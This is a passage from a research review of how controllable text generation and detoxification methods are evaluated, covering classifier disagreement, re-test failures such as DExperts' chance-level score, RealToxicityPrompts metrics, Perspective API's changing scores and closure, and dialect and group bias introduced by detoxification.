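Lorandi and Belz conclude that SLOR corrects a bias against fluent but unlikely text. Low perplexity and high SLOR are both good, so the correlation between them should be close to −1 if the two measures agree. It was only −0.07 across all systems but −0.98 without the prompted models, so nearly all the disagreement comes from those models.

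The main reason may be a few very improbable outputs rather than rare words, since such outputs can greatly raise an average perplexity while hardly affecting an average SLOR. If nine texts have a perplexity of 30 and a tenth has 20,000, the average is 2,027. SLOR uses logarithms, and averaging the logarithms of these ten perplexities gives the equivalent of 57. Liu and colleagues traced PPLM's perplexity of 142 in their own tests to occasional very improbable texts.

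SLOR does not solve the repetition problem and can make it worse. Once a text has repeated "Tuvalu" several times, the next "Tuvalu" is almost certain in context but still very rare on its own, so it adds about 13.8 to the sum, far above the sentence's average of 4.1. This may partly explain why CTRL has both the highest SLOR and the lowest diversity. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) cites earlier arguments that SLOR strongly predicts whether people find a sentence acceptable, but those arguments concern single sentences, not the repetitive passages that steering can produce.

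### Twelve systems on the same prompts

Published scores for controlled generation are hard to compare because nearly every paper uses its own prompts and judge. Lorandi and Belz searched a large archive of language-processing papers in September 2023 and found 110 that proposed a new model or control method. Of these, 44 controlled sentiment, topic or keywords, and only ten of those had released both code and trained models. They dropped two of the ten because their topics did not match the others', then added CTRL, PPLM and two chat models from 2023, Falcon 40B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat.

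Each system ran on four sets of prompts with three random seeds. The sets contain 35 prompts from the PPLM experiments, 5,000 neutral web prompts from the DExperts experiments, 1,571 story openings and 625 captions. The averages are weighted by set size, so the web prompts account for 69% of a score and the PPLM prompts for 0.5%.

Three classifiers evaluated each attribute. For sentiment, DistilBERT and T5 were trained on the same film reviews, and DeBERTa on Yelp reviews.

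| System | DistilBERT (%) | T5 (%) | DeBERTa (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.8 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| DisCup | 92.9 | 92.5 | 89.1 | 91.5 |
| GeDi | 95.0 | 97.6 | 81.0 | 91.2 |
| PPLM | 74.8 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 73.8 |
| BOLT | 65.0 | 62.6 | 63.2 | 63.6 |
| CAT-PAW | 61.2 | 60.8 | 61.2 | 61.1 |
| DExperts | 50.5 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 50.4 |

(DisCup also steers with trained prompts.) The classifiers agree on most systems but differ by almost 17 points on GeDi. GeDi leads Prior CTG by nearly five points when scored by T5 alone but trails it by eleven when scored by DeBERTa alone. On labelled Yelp reviews, 98% of the texts DeBERTa classified as positive were positive, but it missed 27% of the positive ones. GeDi's weaker results were also on positive text, so some of its apparent failures may be DeBERTa's classification errors.

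The ranking also depends on how the three classifiers' results are combined. Under a majority vote, GeDi rises to 97.4% and first place, because DistilBERT and T5 can outvote DeBERTa. Lorandi and Belz used the average to avoid this. DistilBERT and T5 were trained on the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent classifiers. But the DeBERTa classifier came from the team behind Prior CTG, who had used it to evaluate their own system.

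All three topic classifiers were trained on AG News, the same collection of news articles from which Prior CTG learned its topics. This probably helped Prior CTG rank first. PPLM's score also depended on the classifier: it was 65.9% with one and 81.9% with another.

The re-test's topic comparison was meant to cover world news, sport, business and science, but the list that matches these to each system's own topics includes only science for PPLM and CAT-PAW. Science was the easiest topic for every system, so PPLM's 72.1% and CAT-PAW's 62.0% seem to come from an easier task than Prior CTG's 84.3%.

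### Original and re-tested scores

For six systems, Lorandi and Belz could compare their results with the published ones on the same prompts.

| System | Attribute | Original (%) | Re-test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | Sentiment | 99.7 | 91.6 |
| DisCup | Sentiment | 94.3 | 92.2 |
| DExperts | Sentiment | 95.4 | 50.5 |
| BOLT | Sentiment | 80.1 | 64.9 |
| PPLM | Sentiment | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| CAT-PAW | Sentiment | 52.1 | 65.2 |
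| Prior CTG | Topic | 97.8 | 89.7 |
| CAT-PAW | Topic | 49.1 | 76.5 |

When re-tested, five of the eight scores fell and three rose. The correlation between the original and new scores was 0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few pairs. Lorandi and Belz conclude that published claims may substantially misrepresent what these systems can do.

Leaving out DExperts raises that correlation to about 0.74, which would suggest that published scores are inflated or uneven but still a fair guide to which systems control well. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether the DExperts result is right.

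### Why DExperts scored 50%

A system that ignores its instructions gets exactly 50% on this test. If an unsteered model writes positive text a share *s* of the time, it succeeds with probability *s* when the target is positive and 1 − *s* when the target is negative. The average is

[*s* + (1 − *s*)] / 2 = 1/2,

whatever *s* is. The original 95.4% was the same kind of average, combining 94.5% positive text when the goal was positive with 96.2% negative text when the goal was negative. In the re-test, all three classifiers put DExperts within half a point of 50%.

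A result of exactly 50% suggests that there was no steering at all, since even a method that worked badly would probably move the text a little. A likely reason is the study's setting for α, the steering strength of DExperts. The study lists it as 0.0, which returns the base model unchanged, whereas Liu and colleagues had used 3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative text.

Lorandi and Belz note the large drop but don't explain it or comment on the setting. The list could contain a misprint, or some other fault in the set-up could have caused the drop. Other evidence also suggests that DExperts does steer. In the original study, human judges preferred it to GPT-2, CTRL, PPLM and a further-trained GPT-2 in 62–78% of comparisons when the task was to turn a positive opening negative. Leong and colleagues found that it clearly reduced toxicity in their own tests. The 50.4% is therefore poor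 evidence against the method.

Multi CTG, an earlier method by the team behind Prior CTG, has the same problem. It had to produce text with both a given sentiment and a given topic. With two sentiments and four topics, text generated without regard to the instructions would match the sentiment 50% of the time, the topic 25% and both 12.5%. Multi CTG scored 50.1%, 24.9% and 12.5%.

In an earlier study using the same published code and model, *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques*, the same researchers reported 84.9% for sentiment and 84.5% for topic (Lorandi and Belz, 2024). A change of classifiers could hardly explain a fall from those scores to chance. It looks as if the later test either never passed the requested attributes to the model or compared the outputs with the wrong targets.

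Including an unsteered GPT-2 in the comparison would have made both problems easier to notice and given the other scores a baseline. PPLM's sentiment score of 73.8% is 24 points above the score without control, while CAT-PAW's 61.1% is only 11 points above it.

### When the same judge returns

The 2024 study reran the evaluation with the original prompts, code and classifiers to check whether the published scores could be reproduced. The new scores were close to the originals, but almost none matched exactly. Prior CTG scored 99.3% for sentiment (originally 99.7%) and 98.2% for topic (originally 97.8%). All 31 of the original rankings between pairs of systems held.

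Prior CTG's high scores were not a reporting error. They fell to 91.6% and 89.7% only in the later re-test, which used different judges. For topic, a change in the scoring rule may explain part of the drop. The original script apparently checked only whether a text meant to be about business passed the business classifier's threshold, so a report on a football club's finances could pass even if it was mainly about sport. In the re-test, the business classifier had to give a higher probability than the classifiers for the other three topics.

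The sentiment drop is harder to explain. Prior CTG scored 92.3% with the original DeBERTa classifier across all four sets of prompts, almost the same as with the two new classifiers. However, most of those prompts were new, and the study doesn't report DeBERTa's score on the 35 original ones separately.

The rerun also revealed an error that readers could not have detected from the original paper. The paper reports measuring toxicity with Perspective API, but the published script used a different classifier, whose scores were closer to the published ones than Perspective API's were.

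### Two attributes at once

When a user asks for text with two properties, such as a cheerful text about sport, papers often report the average of the sentiment and topic accuracies rather than the share of texts that get both right. The average can be much higher than that share. A system that always gets the sentiment right and never the topic averages 50%, even though none of its texts meets the request.

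If a controller's accuracy is *s* on one attribute and *t* on another, the share of its texts with both attributes must lie between *s* + *t* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *s* and *t*. If success on one attribute is independent of success on the other, the share is *s* · *t*.

| System | Sentiment (%) | Topic (%) | Average (%) | Both (%) | *s* · *t* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
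| Prior CTG | 85.5 | 64.9 | 75.2 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| PPLM | 59.7 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 51.9 | 51.7 |
| Llama 2, instruction only | 87.6 | 55.7 | 71.6 | 48.4 | 48.8 |
| Multi CTG | 50.1 | 24.9 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Only about half of PPLM's texts had both attributes, although its average score was 73.2%. The joint scores are close to the products of the individual attribute scores, so the systems seem to succeed or fail on the two attributes almost independently. If a system independently achieved each of three attributes in 80% of texts, its average would still be 80%, but only about 51% of texts would have all three.

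Lorandi and Belz write that PPLM had the best average and joint scores, but their table shows Prior CTG ahead on both. The two scores rank the systems in the same order here, though the rankings can differ. For example, a system with accuracies of 95% and 55% on two attributes has a higher average than one with 74% on both, but if successes on the two attributes are independent, it would produce fewer texts with both (52% against 55%).

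Results for keyword control are similar, although a program can check for keywords without a classifier. BOLT included at least one of the requested words in 99% of its texts, but all of them in only 26.7%. C BART, which edits a sentence by inserting and replacing words, included all of them every time.

### Human judges disagree too

The re-test used no human judges and did not test toxicity. Lorandi and Belz acknowledge that automatic scores may miss coherence, creativity and appropriateness. They also cite research in which automatic measures of generated text often correlated more with each other than with human judgements.

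Human ratings can be hard to reproduce, though. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser (2024), in *ReproHum #0927-03*, repeated the human fluency test from the DExperts paper. They recruited 96 people for 960 comparisons between DExperts and another system, with three people judging each pair. The share of responses rating DExperts more fluent than GPT-2 rose from 30% in the original study to 39% in the repeat. Against DAPT, a version of GPT-2 with further training on selected text, the share rose from 26% to 42%. Participants chose "equally fluent" less often than in the original study, and Dinkar and colleagues concluded they could not reproduce the original results.

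The participants hardly agreed with each other. Their average agreement was 0.13 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When seven of them repeated the task about a month later, their agreement with their own earlier answers was only 0.46.

Such low agreement makes three judges per comparison too few. If *a* is the agreement between two people, a standard formula estimates the reliability of an average over *k* people as

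*k* · *a* / [1 + (*k* − 1) · *a*].

With *a* = 0.13, this gives roughly 0.31 for three people and 0.75 for twenty. When Dinkar and colleagues collected judgements from twenty people on part of the data, all the comparisons changed, and the one between DExperts and DAPT reversed.

The question was also unclear. The instructions defined a fluent sentence as grammatical and coherent but didn't explain coherence, and one of the sample answers seemed to contradict the definition. Dinkar and colleagues tried a version that asked people to look for bad grammar, repetition and "word salad", but agreement stayed low. The continuations were at most 20 tokens long and often stopped mid-sentence, so people had little to judge.

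This repeat covered only fluency, so it doesn't cast doubt on the original finding that people noticed the change in sentiment. But it does suggest that small differences in human fluency ratings are weak evidence, such as CoCon's 3.73 with its adversarial loss and 3.79 without it.

### Language models as judges

In 2025 and 2026, researchers often used a language model to judge the output instead. Fereidouni and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check whether a concept still appeared, while An and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge politeness. A language model can judge almost any attribute that a prompt can describe, so researchers don't need to train a classifier for each one.

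The evidence for these judges is mixed. In *RAVEL* (2026), a language model preferred the same text as human raters in 88–92% of pairs, depending on the writing task. But much of this agreement depended on showing the judge a good reference text, which made a difference of 36% in one task. In tests of attribute control, a prompt has many acceptable continuations and there is usually no reference to show.

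Getting the same score repeatedly from a language model judge does not show that the score is accurate. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared locally run language models with human raters and found that a judge can give very stable scores while showing only limited agreement with people. Averaging several runs of such a judge reduces random variation but not bias.

Reliability also varies with the attribute. *JudgeProfile* (2026) measured how often pairs of language-model judges agreed on which of two answers had more of an attribute. They agreed 92% of the time on humour and 88% on politeness, but only 73% on readability. When two judges preferred different answers overall, they still agreed 85% of the time on politeness, but only 68% on readability. Language models may therefore judge politeness more consistently than whether steering has made a text harder to read.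 But agreement doesn't show that the judges are right, because models trained on similar data can share errors, as classifiers do.

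## How far do these methods reduce toxic output?

Much of the evidence on detoxification comes from one set of prompts, RealToxicityPrompts, and one automatic toxicity classifier, Perspective API. The results depend heavily on how the test counts toxic texts and on when the classifier scored them.

### The worst of 25 continuations

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) takes its prompts from 100,000 sentences on English web pages linked on Reddit. Because toxic sentences are rare on the web, it samples 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale. The first half of each sentence, about twelve tokens, is the prompt. The roughly 22,000 prompts that score at least 0.5 count as toxic, and the other 77,000 as non-toxic.

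The model generates 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens, and Perspective API scores the toxicity of each continuation without its prompt. Average maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more.

Suppose there are two prompts with three continuations each. The toxicity scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for the first prompt and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 for the second. Average maximum toxicity and toxicity probability are then both 0.5, although only one of the six continuations is toxic.

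Both figures describe the worst case. If every continuation has the same chance *q* of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic text among *n* is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With *q* = 0.03, this is 0.53 for 25 continuations, 0.26 for ten and 0.03 for one.

The smallest GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 0.88 on toxic prompts and 0.48 on non-toxic ones. GPT-3 has more than a thousand times as many parameters but scored almost the same, at 0.87 and 0.50. CTRL scored 0.50 on non-toxic prompts with its code for web links and 0.44 with its Wikipedia code. The Wikipedia code had greatly reduced toxicity when there was no prompt, but a prompt of a dozen words of ordinary web text reversed most of that reduction.

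### The first comparison of methods

Gehman and colleagues then tried several ways of detoxifying the smallest GPT-2. The table gives the toxicity probability for each.

| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| A tag for non-toxic text, as in CTRL | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| A list of banned words | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Higher logits for non-toxic words | 0.39 | 0.80 |
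| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| PPLM | 0.17 | 0.49 |

Banning swearwords and slurs helped little, presumably because a text can be toxic without containing a banned word. Further training on about 150,000 web documents worked much better.

PPLM has the lowest scores, but they are based on ten continuations per prompt instead of 25. The researchers reduced the number because PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for GPT-2. If all prompts were equally risky, PPLM's score of 0.17 on non-toxic prompts would rise to 0.37 with 25 continuations. Prompts differ in risk, so the true figure is between 0.17 and 0.37. The same calculation gives a range of 0.49 to 0.81 for toxic prompts. PPLM probably reduced toxicity, but perhaps no more than further training did.

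No method worked on every prompt. For 327 prompts, every model, steered or unsteered, produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of about 0.9 or higher. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. Others looked harmless but contained an opening quotation mark or an unfinished phrase such as "full of".

### DExperts and its rivals

Liu and colleagues ran the test on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 non-toxic prompts, or 1,000 for PPLM because it is slow. They set the steering strength of DExperts to 2.0. They trained its anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators considered toxic, and its expert on comments that no annotator considered toxic.

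| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.6 |
| Expert alone, no base model | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.6 |
| Further training on clean text | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.0 |
| DExperts, small helpers | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.2 |
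| DExperts, large helpers | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 |

DExperts with large expert and anti-expert models cut toxicity probability by three quarters, with a moderate rise in perplexity. GeDi reduced it less and more than doubled perplexity. The expert alone reduced toxicity little, even though it was trained only on clean comments, so most of the reduction depends on subtracting the anti-expert. But subtracting the anti-expert without adding the expert made the text less fluent and less varied (Distinct-3 fell from 0.85 to 0.73).

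PPLM had almost no effect here, a much weaker result than in the earlier test. The number of continuations explains part of the difference. The base model was also larger, and Liu and colleagues had to retrain PPLM's classifier to fit it. Different settings may explain the rest, so this result is only weak evidence that PPLM can't reduce toxicity.

DExperts reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi when trained on only about 650 toxic comments, less than 0.4% of the original set, and an equally small non-toxic set. More data continued to improve the results. Training on a set of this size took about three minutes on one graphics card, so a developer could build an anti-expert for one community's idea of harmful language.

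One of the baselines was trained further on the 2% of web documents that Perspective API had scored as least toxic, so the same tool was used to select the training data and judge the result. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann et al.) names DExperts itself as an example of this circularity. That seems too strong, since human annotators labelled the comments that its helpers learned from. But the annotations came from a competition run by Jigsaw, which developed Perspective, so the helpers and Perspective probably reflect similar ideas of toxicity.

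### What human raters noticed

Liu and colleagues also had people compare the texts. For 120 of the prompts, they paired two continuations by DExperts with two by each rival, and three people rated each pair. The raters judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse, a much smaller gain than the fall in toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.128 suggests.

The difference probably comes mostly from how the automatic test counts. It scores the worst of 25 continuations, while raters saw only one from each model. If every prompt were equally risky, GPT-2's toxicity probability of 0.520 would mean that 2.9% of its continuations were toxic, and DExperts' 0.128 would mean 0.5%. Surana and colleagues measured a similar rate directly. They generated one continuation per non-toxic prompt with the smallest GPT-2, and about 4.2% scored as toxic.

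There were so few toxic texts that even a perfect controller would win few comparisons just by removing them. If the raters' 10% is a gap in percentage points, it is about 24 of the 240 pairs, and it probably includes milder differences in tone. Both results can therefore be right. Someone reading one text would seldom notice DExperts' effect, but a company generating millions of texts would have far fewer toxic ones.

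When Surana and colleagues then added DExperts, none of the continuations scored as toxic. On prompts from ToxiGen, which lead toward stereotypes rather than open insults, 1.5% did, which they describe as brittleness. However, they did not compare DExperts with plain GPT-2 on ToxiGen, and they allowed 30 tokens for the ToxiGen continuations instead of 20. A greater concern is that Perspective API systematically misses implicit hate speech, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, so some of the 98.5% that passed may have been hateful.

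### PPLM against hostile prompts

Dathathri and colleagues used human judges to test whether PPLM reduces toxicity. They gave GPT-2 ten adversarial triggers, mostly meaningless strings that a search program had optimised to provoke racist output. For each trigger, four volunteers labelled 50 texts generated with PPLM and 50 without. The number of toxic texts fell from 318 of 500 (63.6%) without PPLM to 23 (4.6%) with it, and every trigger lost most of its effect.

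The results were much weaker for three ordinary prefixes, each a single word naming an ethnic or religious group. Toxicity fell from 10% to 6% for one and from 12% to 4% for another, but rose from 8% to 10% for the third. Each prefix had only 50 texts, so the rise was from four toxic texts to five. None of the three changes was statistically significant.

The triggers left much more room for improvement, but they may also be easier to disrupt. The search had fitted them closely to GPT-2, so almost any change to the model's activations might make them less effective, even a change unrelated to toxicity. Dathathri and colleagues report no experiment with random changes of the same size, which could have tested this. The explanation would fit PPLM's poor result on ordinary web prompts in the DExperts comparison.

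Both Dathathri and colleagues and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could also run a controller in reverse, to produce toxic text.

### A judge that kept changing

Jigsaw retrained Perspective API from time to time and did not announce every update. Users could not call an older version to check an earlier result.

Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 and found that the number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. They call this a 49% reduction, but these counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had changed the other way.

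Some of the old scores were clearly wrong. The score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and that for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Many of the prompts newly scored as toxic contained swearwords in unusual forms, which the old version had missed. Retraining seems to have made Perspective API a better classifier, but scores from different years were no longer comparable.

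The changes also affected rankings on HELM, a public benchmark of language models, which had added models at different times and kept their original toxicity scores. Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same texts again in April 2023, when HELM was only about six months old. The share of toxic texts changed for 13 of the 37 models, which led to 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic.

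Comparisons of detoxification methods had the same problem. In its 2022 paper, UDDIA was compared with baseline scores taken from the DExperts paper. When the outputs were rescored within months of publication, UDDIA's average maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236, and the older methods' scores fell too. UDDIA then looked worse relative to the other methods, and further training on clean text looked better.

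The main DExperts result held up better. GPT-2 Large still had the highest average maximum toxicity of the six systems, and DExperts had the lowest. The order of these two is therefore more trustworthy than their original scores of 0.527 and 0.314. The retraining probably also explains much of why later papers, such as the SASA paper, report lower toxicity for unsteered GPT-2 Large.

Researchers can introduce a further error by scoring new continuations but keeping the old labels for the prompts. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this makes models look less toxic than they do when the same version scores both, especially on toxic prompts. Half of the prompts labelled toxic would no longer count as toxic if rescored, so the group is milder than its label suggests. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their generated texts with the scores and scoring date, so that others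 can rescore everything with one version.

### What a score of 0.5 means

Even a fixed version of Perspective API would have measured toxicity imperfectly. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the labelling instructions for the training data let annotators mark a comment as toxic if it met either of these two conditions.

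When Gehman and colleagues judged texts themselves, they agreed with Perspective API on 88% of 100 web documents but only 80% of 100 texts by GPT-2. If only a few percent of texts are toxic, disagreement on one in five means that false alarms could make up much of the texts counted as toxic. Taking the highest of 25 scores adds to the problem, since that score is especially likely to be an overestimate.

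The classifier can also miss toxicity that depends on the prompt, because it scores only the continuation. For example, it can give a low score to harmless-looking words that complete an insult.

Gehman and colleagues treat the score as a probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, which is far more than on the web. The difference can be large. Suppose a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of toxicity when half of all texts are toxic. That is odds of 9 to 1. If only 2% of texts are toxic, the odds become

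9 × (0.02 / 0.98) = 0.18,

which is a probability of about 16%. A score of 0.5 would correspond to only 2%. Scores can still rank texts from the same source, but the threshold of 0.5 has no fixed meaning, and a "toxicity probability" based on it isn't literally the probability that readers will encounter toxic text.

### What replaces Perspective API

Perspective API closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw says that AI capabilities have evolved and that demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. It stopped accepting requests for access or higher quotas after February 2026.

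Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study the service. Besides the work on language models, these include 83 that treat it as a baseline for detecting abuse, 50 that use it to study online discussion, and 18 critiques. Hartmann and colleagues also released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to preserve a record. Researchers can use these scores to compare a new classifier with the old one, but not to score a new model's output.

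Perspective has no direct replacement. Detoxify, which the CausalDetox experiments used, is open, so researchers can keep using the same version. But it was trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions, so it inherits much of Perspective's definition of toxicity, and according to its documentation it scores profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intention. OpenAI's moderation service is free and has thirteen categories, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, so silent updates would again be a problem.

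Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that take their definition of harmful text from a written policy in the prompt. Developers can therefore choose what counts as toxic, but two studies using the same model may measure different things if their policies differ. *TriEval* (2026) uses a general language model as the judge because Perspective could change between versions. This avoids the problem only if the judging model and its prompt stay fixed.

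Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers calibrated against them. They ask researchers who use language models as judges to publish the prompt and settings. Many studies had not switched from Perspective API by 2026. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) used it to score models such as Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and Zhang and colleagues used it when training models to rewrite their own toxic sentences. Researchers will not be able to repeat those measurements with the same tool after December.

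### Recent models on the old prompts

Newer base models without safety training can be nearly as toxic as GPT-2. In the TIDE experiments, unsteered Llama 3.1-8B scored almost as high for toxicity as GPT-2 Large, although Qwen3-4B scored much lower.

Instruction-tuned models produce less toxic output, but later training can undo part of the improvement. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave about 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts to instruction-tuned models and to reasoning models made from them. Some of the reasoning models were trained on worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, and others through reinforcement learning. Perspective API scored only the final answers. The table gives expected toxicity, averaged over the models in each group.

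| Models | Neutral instructions (%) | Told to avoid toxicity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 17.7 | 13.5 |
| After reinforcement learning for reasoning | 31.4 | 20.9 |
| After fine-tuning on reasoning examples | 41.9 | 40.9 |

These scores are not directly comparable with GPT-2's from 2020, because the selection of prompts and the version of Perspective API differ. In the table, reinforcement learning raised toxicity, but instructing the models to avoid toxic output still reduced it. After fine-tuning on reasoning examples, the same instruction made almost no difference.

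The fine-tuned models also refused about three quarters of a set of factual questions from 2023 and answered almost none correctly, although the material fell within their training period. The fine-tuning had evidently caused damage beyond toxicity, so the 41.9% may be a poor guide to reasoning models trained more carefully. Kini and colleagues suggest measuring how far a model's output probabilities have shifted from those of the original instruction-tuned model, since larger shifts often accompanied larger losses in safety. They also recommend that developers report toxicity alongside reasoning scores, because in their tests toxicity got worse while accuracy on mathematics rose.

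## Do these methods reduce bias or move it?

A toxicity score measures only one kind of harm, insulting text. A language model can also repeat stereotypes in polite language, for example by making every nurse a woman, and the pattern may be visible only across many texts. It can also serve some groups worse than others, by handling their dialect poorly or by changing the subject when a minority group is mentioned. A controller that reduces insults may leave these harms unchanged or make them worse.

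### How a classifier's error reaches the text

Most detoxification methods depend on comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two problems with this data. Annotators who don't know African-American English (AAE) often mistake it for toxic language. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are unusually common among the toxic examples. A classifier can then score well in training by treating the dialect or the group name as a sign of toxicity.

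Perspective API shows signs of this. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found that it gave 27.9% of AAE tweets a toxicity score above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in White-Aligned English (WAE), their term for the English typical of white users. The tweets differed in content, so classifier bias may not explain the whole gap.

A controller can greatly magnify such an error. Suppose a language model assigns "gay" and "tall" equal probability as the next word after "My neighbour is", while a classifier gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.95 of leading to harmless text. Multiplying by the classifier's probabilities makes "gay" 0.74 times as likely as "tall". Raising those probabilities to the power of 30 first, as GeDi's developers recommend for toxicity, makes it about 0.0001 times as likely. Further training on "clean" text has a similar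 effect because text in the mislabelled dialect is missing from the training set.

### The same message in two dialects

Xu and colleagues tested four methods on the 345-million-parameter GPT-2: further training on non-toxic comments, PPLM, GeDi, and an output filter that generates ten continuations and keeps the least toxic. They measured the steered models' perplexity on non-toxic, human-written tweets, using pairs with the same meaning in African American English (AAE) and White-Aligned English (WAE). Perplexity here shows how well a model can still predict a group's language, not how fluently the model writes.

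Steering raised perplexity on all the tweets, but most on those in African American English (AAE) and those that mentioned minorities. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English (WAE) and 4.3 on tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Unsteered GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on AAE as on WAE, and strong steering with GeDi increased that ratio to almost 400.

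The figure of 400 exaggerates how much GeDi harms the text it generates. At its recommended strength, GeDi's perplexity on existing tweets was nearly infinite, yet in other tests it produced readable text at that strength. Xu and colleagues therefore also had crowdworkers compare each method's continuations of 50 AAE and 50 WAE prompts with plain GPT-2's. All four methods reduced toxicity. GeDi harmed relevance the most, and more than 80% of crowdworkers found its continuations less on topic than GPT-2's. Further training was the only method they did not rate less fluent than GPT-2.

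Quality was consistently lower for AAE prompts. Annotators preferred GeDi's continuations for relevance half as often with AAE prompts as with WAE prompts. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the general loss of quality probably comes from training on website comments and testing on tweets. They argue that the gap between dialects could push AAE speakers to use another form of English to get good answers. They also mention Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

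### Filtering before and after training

Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, tested PPLM and two kinds of filter on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The training filter removed documents that Perspective API scored above a toxicity threshold, and the strictest threshold kept 22% of all documents. The output filter generated up to four continuations and used a separate classifier to choose one. The table gives the probability that at least one of 25 generated texts is toxic.

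| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No detoxification | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Output filter | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The researchers looked for uneven damage by comparing the loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) on texts about or by different groups, mainly for the training filter. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. Filtering raised both losses, but it raised the loss for women more. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most on texts about Hispanic Americans, although the unfiltered model had predicted them best. In these cases the filter created a new bias instead of amplifying an old one. The filter also harmed predictions of AAE more than WAE, and the unfiltered model had already been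 worse on AAE.

The output filter raised the loss by only 0.09 to 0.13 for every group, which looks like a much better result. But Welbl and colleagues prove that an output filter can be severely biased without affecting this measure much. If the filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the filtered model gives each text at least ε times its original probability. For a text of *n* tokens, the loss per token can therefore rise by at most

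−(1/*n*) · ln ε.

A filter that rejected 99% of texts about women and none about men would nearly eliminate texts about women from the output, but it would raise the per-token loss on a 100-token text by at most 0.046. The small, even figures for the output filter are therefore weak evidence that it is fair.

Human ratings also showed that, after strong detoxification, most of the texts Perspective API still scored above 0.75 were false alarms. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's texts with scores above 0.5, and in 30.2% of such texts from the model with the strictest training filter. This share can rise because other high-scoring texts have disappeared, so the model may not have written about gay people more often. Still, the increase suggests that lowering the score further would mostly remove mentions of a group.

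The automatic scores may also overstate the difference between dialects. With the strictest training filter, the toxicity probability was 0.22 for AAE prompts and 0.14 for WAE prompts. Human raters saw no clear difference, with average toxicity of 0.02 and 0.04 and standard errors about as large. Their ratings for AAE prompts fell from 0.11 to 0.02, so the filter seems to have reduced toxic replies to these prompts while making the model worse at predicting AAE.

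Both teams put much of the blame on the labelled data and the classifiers. Welbl and colleagues write that the trade-off is "not necessarily unavoidable" if future classifiers are less biased. Xu and colleagues recommend better annotation and training methods that account for biased data, but say the best such methods are still far from perfect.

### Asking for the unwanted text

Self-debiasing needs no labelled comments at all. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, describe the unwanted behaviour to the model in words and use its reaction to correct its ordinary output. For each new token, the method works as follows:

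1. The model reads the text so far, *x*, and computes the ordinary probability *p*(*w*|*x*) of each next token *w*.
2. It reads the same text after an introduction such as "The following text contains a threat:" and computes a second set of probabilities, *p*bad(*w*|*x*).
3. The controller subtracts the second probability from the first, Δ = *p*(*w*|*x*) − *p*bad(*w*|*x*). A negative Δ means that the introduction made the token likelier.
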